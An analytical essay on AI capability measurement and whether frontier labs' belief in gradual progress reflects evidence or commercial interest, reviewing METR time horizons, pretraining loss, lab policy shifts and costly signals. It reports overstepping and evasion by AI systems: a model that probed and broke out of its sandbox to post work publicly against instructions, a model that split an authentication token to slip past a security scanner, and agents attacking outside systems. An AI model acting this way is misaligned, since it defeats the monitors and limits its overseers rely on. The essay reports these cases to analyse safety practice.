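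METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a forum essay, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR's January 2026 update shows time horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. By that estimate, the doubling time has fallen from about seven and a half months to less than four.

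However, equal multiples on this scale aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth across the easier range could be mistaken for a leap in ability.

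The scale also has a ceiling. If the longest tasks in a test take people a day and a model completes nearly all of them, testers know its horizon is at least about a day, but they can't tell whether the next model is twice as good or ten times as good. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Testers are therefore most likely to miss a jump when it occurs in the most capable models.

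In November, OpenAI published the prediction error of its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In these fits, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

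| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Recent pace relative to earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index compared with OpenAI's version (iXBT) | 14 points a year | 16.4 points a year | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's version of the index (METR) | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon (*metr time horizons now 10x year*) | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 2.1 times, in doublings a year |
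| OpenAI's prediction error (Cotra and Denain) | Fall of 0.022 a year | Fall of 0.156 a year | 7.1 times |

The measurements cover different models and periods, and the Epoch comparison mixes two versions of an index, so the ratios shouldn't be expected to match exactly. A deeper reason for the disagreement is that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat.

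If he's right, and he seems to be, nobody can say exactly how large a jump in general ability was. This is a problem both for the continuity premise, which rules out large jumps, and for critics who claim to have seen one. The safest reading of these four series is that progress sped up in 2026. They show less clearly that there was a leap from one model to the next.

Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that a sufficiently drastic acceleration would still count as a jump for their purposes, provided that capabilities had accelerated relative to inputs and not merely over time. All four measurements track progress over time, so they don't show whether an acceleration meets this condition.

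### Skills that arrived suddenly

Shah and colleagues can tolerate surprises that are fairly small, rare and confined to narrow skills. OpenAI's experience with mathematics tests how reassuring those limits are. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

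GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. That seems a modest gain given the difference between a fluent chatbot and a system that settles open problems in mathematics, although later stages of training also contributed to that difference.

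Pachocki says that OpenAI had no obvious way of knowing in advance which abilities would appear at which level of error. It saw transformative skills in mathematics and hacking emerge once the error was below 0.8. He expects more new skills between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A fall in the error from 0.80 to 0.76 would have taken nearly two years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but takes about three months at the 2026 pace.

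This doesn't clearly break the limit on size. Shah and colleagues define a jump that large as going from complete inability to reliable success, and solving some open problems isn't reliable success. But their definition fits discoveries poorly. Lewis points out that any success rate above zero is transformative for scientific breakthroughs, and a higher rate is a bonus. The same presumably applies to finding a catastrophic flaw in widely used software.

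It is also hard to say how rare the surprises have been. AI's abilities in mathematics and hacking both surprised OpenAI, and it isn't clear whether they count as two surprises or one. In early December, US agencies and several large technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in breaking codes. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz connected this with a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, but was still waiting for clearer facts, so it is too early to count the episode as another surprise.

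There is better evidence that surprises are limited to particular kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed its research work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

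Judgment also remains a weak point. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark implies, and he thinks the gap is widening. But employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, in which case the models' success rates would understate their progress.

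So far, a model's weak skills have probably limited what it can accomplish with its strong ones, but this limit could disappear quickly. Suppose a project has five stages, and a model succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time but at the fifth only 20% of the time. It completes the whole project about 16% of the time. If the fifth skill alone improves to 95%, that figure rises to 77%. A narrow improvement can therefore make a model's abilities much more general if it removes the last obstacle.

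Gradual progress can also leave developers unsure how close they are to danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A plan that relies on extrapolating trends needs better forecasts than the two Mowshowitz reports: METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

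### The missing inputs

A proper test of the continuity premise would plot general capability against compute, data and research effort. Nobody outside the labs can do this for the leading closed models of 2026, because the labs don't publish enough about these inputs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes even the prediction errors as the kind of figure that labs usually guard as a trade secret. Cotra and Denain could only plot OpenAI's errors against release dates. Their plot shows that the errors began to fall much faster, but not whether inputs grew quickly enough to explain the change.

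OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If so, the fall could easily be consistent with the continuity premise. But readers have only the company's word for this explanation, which is also the one the premise depends on.

METR saw Anthropic's figures on training compute, staffing and algorithmic efficiency, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This is not strong evidence against the premise, because Shah and colleagues also count research effort as an input, including research by AI systems, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

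Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that the true share is below half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of both people and AI.

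Under the formula, what a doubling in the pace of progress means depends heavily on the missing numbers. If R&D compute stayed the same, labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If compute grew in step with labour, each would only have to double. Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure is taken literally and R&D compute stayed the same, the formula predicts progress almost four times as fast, so a doubling would mean that capabilities had grown more slowly than the inputs implied. If AI had instead increased labour by only 50%, the formula would predict a pace 1.25 times as fast, and a doubling would mean that capabilities had grown much faster than the inputs implied.

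METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Research effort is so hard to measure that a defender of the premise can explain almost any acceleration by supposing that effort increased. Unless someone measures effort separately from results, the premise risks becoming unfalsifiable.

Anthropic may hold the relevant figures, but before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other labs go faster, which would increase the danger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that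 the report "is missing too much".

McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, and a lab worried about a race might well hide such details. But whatever the labs believe, commercial interest also gives them a reason to withhold the evidence that could show whether their premise is true. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its prediction errors even though doing so helped its competitors.

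### What OpenAI's tests missed

Even perfect data on capabilities and inputs would not show whether safety lessons transfer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of its own staff access to the model and monitored it. The model soon began to misbehave in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught.

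In one case, staff asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and told it to post the results only on Slack. The model instead followed the task's public instructions, which called for posting results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

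In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner.

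OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

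OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it has a good case. Tests written beforehand were unlikely to include every trick the model found. Limited use revealed the failures while they were still small, and the staff learned enough from them to improve both the tests and the model. People who expect gradual progress predict this sort of warning. It also helped that the model did not hide what it was doing.

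A critic can cite the same episode as a case where evidence of safety from earlier models did not transfer to a later one. The sandbox had seemed adequate only because earlier models gave up, so their failure to escape said little about whether it would contain a more persistent model. This resembles Soares's argument that a system may accept restrictions only until it can overcome them, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had hostile goals or wanted to escape for its own sake. The first warning also came after the model had reached the outside world, and other participants in the public contest saw its method and used it before OpenAI could withdraw the post.

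Both readings fit because they concern different lessons. The old tests and barriers didn't transfer well to the new model, but watching the model closely, stopping it and fixing the problem still worked. That approach works only if people can notice and survive the first serious failure. They can when a model posts a training method on GitHub, but a more capable model might do something much worse on its first attempt, or hide what it was doing.

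OpenAI's fixes also haven't been tested against a different failure in a more capable successor. Replaying known incidents mainly shows whether the safeguards would catch those incidents again. In the same month, OpenAI had to respond after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence would be more persuasive if OpenAI published predictions of which safeguards would hold for its next model, then reported how many predictions had failed.

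The lessons also came from a small group of employees using a model that the company hadn't put on sale. Public release might have revealed more, since outsiders try things that employees don't, but it would also have given millions of people access to a model that could break out of its sandbox. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence for monitored use of new models than for selling them.

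## When the labs changed their stated views, and what else changed then

If commercial interest led OpenAI to expect gradual progress, its views should have shifted when its interests did. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, so there seems to be a shift that we could date. But the early record is less clear than that summary, and at least one OpenAI researcher was arguing for gradual progress before the company had anything to sell.

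### From "go vertical" to "one smooth curve"

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", because software that improves itself would speed up its own improvement, but he said it might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. Altman then ran Y Combinator, which funds startups, and had no AI lab of his own.

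In January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk about an article on the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability too fast for anyone to respond. Sutskever reasoned that if this could happen, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help unscrupulous people with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued the company for allegedly abandoning its mission.

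The email shows that OpenAI considered recruitment, a competitive need, when deciding how much to share. It also shows what Sutskever thought would follow from a hard takeoff, but not that he expected one.

The best-known documents from *Musk v. OpenAI* are about control and money. In a 2015 email, Altman told Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In private notes from 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" These documents are strong evidence that the founders had competitive and financial motives, but they don't link those motives to a view about how smoothly AI would progress.

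Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, still one of the main arguments for gradual progress, in February 2018, while he worked at OpenAI. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no commercial product, so at least one person there held the gradual view before the company had revenue to protect, though Altman did not necessarily share it.

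In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that technological progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". Ten years earlier, he had used the same image to warn of a possible loss of control. The table lists the main statements and decisions between those dates, alongside what else was happening at the time.

| Date | Statement or decision | Evidence at the time | Commercial position |
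|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman thinks progress could suddenly "go vertical" or be barely noticeable | Neural networks do well at recognizing images, but nobody has published scaling laws for language models | OpenAI starts in December as a nonprofit |
| January 2016 | Sutskever treats a hard takeoff as a reason to share less later | Little research ties general ability to compute | No product; openness helps recruitment |
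| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, citing misuse | GPT-2 writes coherent paragraphs | OpenAI creates a for-profit arm in March; Microsoft invests $1 billion in July |
| 2020 | OpenAI gives outside developers access to GPT-3 | Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws in January | GPT-3 becomes OpenAI's first commercial product |
| 2022 | OpenAI argues that deployment teaches it about misuse, then releases ChatGPT | Two years of outside use of GPT-3 | ChatGPT brings OpenAI a mass market |
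| February 2023 | OpenAI calls a gradual transition safer | OpenAI has predicted GPT-4's error from much smaller training runs | Microsoft has just announced a multibillion-dollar investment |
| March 2025 | OpenAI calls the first AGI "one point along a series" of systems | Studies from 2024 support smooth scaling; reasoning models are new | Losses run to billions a year; the Chinese lab DeepSeek has narrowed OpenAI's lead |
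| September to November 2026 | OpenAI asks for shared limits on AI progress | AI progress has sped up, and agents have attacked outside systems | OpenAI says its safety pause had a "real competitive cost" |

OpenAI's case for learning from deployment also predates ChatGPT. In a 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI said that two years of outside use had taught it things that research alone couldn't have, and that the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most. The post also said that safety research had significant benefits for "the commercial utility of AI systems". OpenAI was therefore openly making a business case alongside the safety case.

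### The GPT-2 dispute

OpenAI's 2025 page gives GPT-2 as its example of the extra caution that, in its view, only an expectation of sudden jumps would justify.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, citing a concern that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder). This concern was about misuse of an existing system, so someone who expected perfectly smooth progress could have shared it.

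OpenAI did release a small version at once, with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It then released versions with 355 million, 774 million and, in November, about 1.5 billion parameters, each roughly two to three times the size of the last. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, it also released samples of the models' output and a tool to help researchers detect machine-written text. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI had watched for malicious use and found none. Some researchers thought the caution had become pointless by then, because others had already replicated GPT-2.

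Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly in March 2025. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the staged release completely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said nothing about the release rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

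According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage also concedes that an immediate full release would probably have turned out fine, but says this doesn't make it responsible given what was known in 2019. Mowshowitz agrees. The concerns look silly only because OpenAI tested them, and he points out that critics in 2019 wanted the whole model opened to everyone immediately, before anyone knew what it would do.

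Brundage seems right about the history. The best defence of OpenAI is that its handling of GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. In 2019 the company called its release decision an experiment and said researchers would eventually need norms for publishing powerful models. But a company could also rehearse for a danger it expected to arrive gradually.

OpenAI later changed the passage. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI wrote that a belief in discontinuity leads to caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power, and that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The page now reads "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release", and presents the caution as a source of safety lessons. Brundage quoted "disproportionate" in his complaint, while Nolan quoted "outsized" in an article on March 7, so OpenAI probably made at least part of the change within days. Adding "initially" corrected a misleading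 statement, but OpenAI still attributes the caution to its old view of AGI, the claim Brundage mainly disputed.

He worried that if the story blamed past caution on a mistaken theory, people who raise concerns now would look alarmist and need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would act. This would be useful to a company under pressure to ship, as OpenAI was. TechCrunch notes that Altman had promised to "pull up some releases" to compete after DeepSeek's success, and that OpenAI reportedly expected to lose as much as $14 billion in 2026.

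Brundage's correction also helps OpenAI. If the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, the company adopted the practice before it had customers, so product revenue can't be the original reason for it. The 2025 retelling is still suspicious, because it turned an early example of the current policy into an example of excessive caution.

In Nolan's article, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, raised a separate problem with iterative deployment. He said it works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from the previous ones. OpenAI argued that they wouldn't, but he didn't find the argument very convincing. The 2019 release met his condition unusually well, because OpenAI had already finished the full model and was releasing progressively larger versions from the same family.

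### Compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that building AGI sooner could make the transition slower. The argument depends on compute overhang, the gap between the compute developers could use and what they actually use. When the gap is large, someone can close it quickly and make a big leap in capability.

In the made-up formula from earlier, every tenfold increase in inputs adds ten points of capability. If the largest training run uses 1% of the suitable chips in the world, a developer who got hold of all of them could train with 100 times the compute and gain 20 points at once. If the largest run already uses 25%, a developer could gain at most about 6 points that way. If developers stopped training for five years while the supply of chips doubled annually, the first one to resume could use 32 times as much compute and gain about 15 points. On this argument,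 it is safer to build early, while chips are scarce, and use new ones as they arrive.

This fills a gap in the continuity premise, which doesn't cover how fast inputs grow. It also implies that an AI company should start now.

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking investment for an expansion of chip production that might require as much as $7 trillion. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded with *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. OpenAI had defended building AGI soon on the grounds that there wouldn't be much spare compute, but its chief executive now wanted to greatly increase the supply of chips.

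The best reply is that an overhang is unused compute, so a large supply isn't itself an overhang. Chip factories take years to build. If labs use each new batch of chips as it arrives, their compute grows quickly but without a sudden jump, and no large unused stock builds up.

That answers the simplest version of the charge, but labs can also redirect chips that are already in use. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its chips for its largest training run and most of the rest to serve customers. It could expand the run tenfold by cutting off the customers. Normally it would lose too much money by doing so, so here commercial incentives make a leap less likely. But once AI systems can do AI research, a lab might decide that running a million automated researchers is worth more than this year's sales, and the more chips there are, the more of these researchers labs can run.

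So Lovely's criticism is mostly right. The overhang argument is a reason to start while compute is scarce, but not a safety reason to make compute abundant. Altman had other reasons for wanting chips, including American competitiveness, and they may be good ones. Still, OpenAI used scarcity to argue for building sooner and then tried to end the scarcity, and both positions supported building more. Motivated reasoning would produce this kind of double standard, but so could an executive pursuing several goals at once.

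Another difficulty doesn't depend on Altman's plans. Building early used up some of the existing overhang, but it also led people to make much more compute than they otherwise would have. The rush of spending after ChatGPT paid for many of today's AI chips.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A system with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

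The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the adjustment must not increase overall risk. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer.

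OpenAI's reason is marginal risk. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, restricting the same ability in a second model prevents less harm. This is reasonable for a single case, but if every lab promises only to be somewhat safer than its most careless competitor, that competitor sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, though OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

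In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the new policy, it would pause for this reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, told Time that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. Anthropic also announced a $30 billion funding round that month.

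Both companies openly gave competition as the reason for their change, and neither justified it by saying that progress would be gradual. This is good evidence that commercial rivalry affects the labs' safety commitments. But it slightly weakens the claim that the labs need the assumption of gradual progress to excuse building the next model, because "our rivals won't stop" is a simpler excuse.

### Asking for a slowdown in 2026

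People usually give more weight to a statement that costs the speaker something. Since September 2026 both companies have made several that seem to.

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AI's abilities showed a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the public excitement and disappointment. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, read this as quietly redefining the scaling laws to describe progress that is uneven over short periods but smooth over long ones. He compared it to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's law about computer chips so that it would still hold.

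By September, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, for two reasons (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

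Amodei had changed his mind about how much time the labs needed and whether they could get it without slowing down. This wasn't a rejection of the continuity premise. He had already written in January that AI might build its own successors within a year or two, and research by AI counts as an input.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so he thought there was little useful work to do with the extra time. This argument implied that slowing down would become worthwhile once models were good enough to study, and he now says they are. A critic could call the argument convenient, since it excuses three years of building. But someone who only wanted an excuse to keep going could have chosen one that wouldn't stop applying as models improved.

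It is less clear how much Amodei gave up by making the statement. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that binds everyone hurts a leading company much less than stopping alone, and might even protect its lead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to list on the stock market. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for the listing, but prefers to take Amodei at his word and look for problems in the proposal.

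OpenAI's statements that month were similarly mixed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf.

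OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 29, is closer to the original dispute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in the Indian Express, OpenAI's proposals cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A monitoring system might, for example, automatically stop a training run when it detects an agent misbehaving.

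In 2025 Brundage had complained that OpenAI was making people prove danger before it would hold back. A real safety case requires the developer to show that going ahead is safe. OpenAI also said safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That reason is in tension with confidence in iterative deployment, because if each level brings new complexity, lessons from the previous level will be less reliable.

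But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the proposals cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. They don't cover releasing a model or using it inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be an enormous improvement. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

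*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki then proposed limits, based partly on prediction error, that no developer would cross until monitoring improved. His reasons come closer to doubting the continuity premise than anything else OpenAI has published. According to The Free Press Journal, he noted that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI researchers might produce an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's argument that the easy discoveries come first. If Pachocki is right, capabilities could improve a lot with fairly little additional research effort.

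On November 30, Amodei and Altman both went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman called a few hours later for limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman presented these limits as a way to preserve human control. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman said the position didn't come naturally to him.

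Both companies still intend to build much more capable systems. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei "has to take this position", because no other position would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to improve everyone's standards. This is the incentive explanation applied to a different belief. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests, so Amodei's claim to have repeatedly given up revenue for the mission is only partly reassuring.

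### What timing can and can't show

OpenAI became more confident in gradual progress as both the evidence for it and the revenue that depended on it grew. Suppose there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would sound more confident by 2025, whether evidence or commercial interest drove its views. Then the fact that it did sound more confident wouldn't favor either explanation.

Pachocki says that consistent returns to scaling around 2017 convinced OpenAI that it needed far more compute than it had planned. If more compute reliably brings more ability, progress is easier to predict and staying at the frontier is much more expensive. The same discovery could therefore have produced both the belief in smooth progress and the need for investors, even if neither influenced the other.

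It is also unclear whether the money or the evidence came first. By public dates the money did, since OpenAI created its for-profit arm ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. In Pachocki's account the evidence came first, but he was writing nine years later as an OpenAI executive. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* gives his account some support. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months. OpenAI was clearly thinking hard about scale before Microsoft invested, although the analysis measured growth in compute and not how much that growth improved the models.

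Even OpenAI's commercial interests didn't all favor the gradual view. Its agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to technology developed before AGI, so a clear AGI moment would have given OpenAI considerable leverage in negotiations. The contract also included a profit-based definition of AGI, which may fit the gradual view, as The Decoder argues.

Episodes are more informative when the evidence and the labs' commercial interests favor different views. In 2026, when the labs had more revenue at stake than ever, they publicized the acceleration and asked for limits. If commercial interest controlled their views, they should have played it down. This counts against the crudest version of the charge, but less against subtler versions, because shared limits do little harm to companies in the lead, and the labs had reason to sound careful after their agents had attacked other people's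 computers. The labs also changed their views mostly about speed and monitoring, and kept the plan of learning from each model to build the next.

In the opposite kind of episode, a lab's interests would change without new evidence. OpenAI's 2025 page comes closest, since competition had just intensified and OpenAI restated its view more strongly without citing any study. But supporting studies had appeared the year before, and OpenAI's staff may have had them in mind.

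Private forecasts would distinguish between the explanations much better than public timelines can. Before each large training run, a lab could record how likely its researchers think a big jump is, and keep the dated answers. If evidence drives their beliefs, the estimates should change after surprising results but not after a funding round. If the estimates fall whenever the company needs to raise money or catch up with a rival, and hardly rise after surprising results, the critics would have a much stronger case.

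## What the labs did when caution was expensive

A leading lab gives up little by calling for limits that would bind everyone. It gives up more when it cancels a finished model or halts a training run, so actions are usually better evidence than statements. If a lab really uses each system to find out whether the next one is safe, it should sometimes get unwelcome results and lose money by acting on them.

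### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief because someone who didn't hold it would expect to lose too much by acting that way. A carmaker that offers a ten-year guarantee shows that it trusts its engineering, because the same guarantee would bankrupt a maker of bad cars.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It defines costly signals slightly differently, as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it later backs down, and describes four kinds. A lab ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It sinks costs when it pays up front, perhaps for a testing facility. Installment costs come later, as when a lab agrees to ongoing outside verification. Reducible costs also come up front, but the lab may recover them. For example,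 research that makes a model easier to interpret can also make it a better product.

Anthropic drew criticism in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Nine months later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it still completed the largest initial public offering on record.

How much a pause should change our view of a lab's sincerity depends on how likely a cynical lab would have been to pause too. Suppose we start out thinking a lab is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that after a public disaster a sincere lab would pause 95% of the time and a cynical one, afraid of lawsuits, 80% of the time. Seeing the pause should raise our estimate that the lab is sincere only from 50% to 54%. Now suppose that nobody outside the company knows about the problem, and that a sincere lab would pause 60% of the time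 and a cynical one 15%. Seeing the lab pause should then raise our estimate from 50% to 80%, and seeing it continue should lower it to 32%.

If commercial interest explains the labs' belief in gradual progress, we would expect them to release models whenever a rival puts pressure on them and hold back only when forced to. If they sincerely practise iterative deployment, we would expect them to stop when tests or experience reveal a problem, even if the public doesn't know about it, and restart once they have dealt with the cause. It is hard to tell which explanation is right when a bad result also causes a scandal, as it often did in 2026, because the labs would have reason to stop in either case.

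| Date | Decision | What caution cost, or would have cost | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains Claude but doesn't release it | A possible head start in chatbots | Worry about speeding up a race |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | The same head start | Reportedly, rumours of a rival chatbot |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update | Very little, since the old version still worked | Users' complaints |
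| April 2026 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners | General sales of its best model | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Time in the race | Its agents had attacked another company |
| August 2026 | Anthropic suspends some tests and training environments | Several weeks of some research | Its models had entered outside systems |
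| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training for 11 days | Time in the race | A research model had reached the internet |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to seven weeks of sales of an improved model | Its researchers' concerns about the model's behaviour |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | No incident, according to Anthropic |

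### Before 2026

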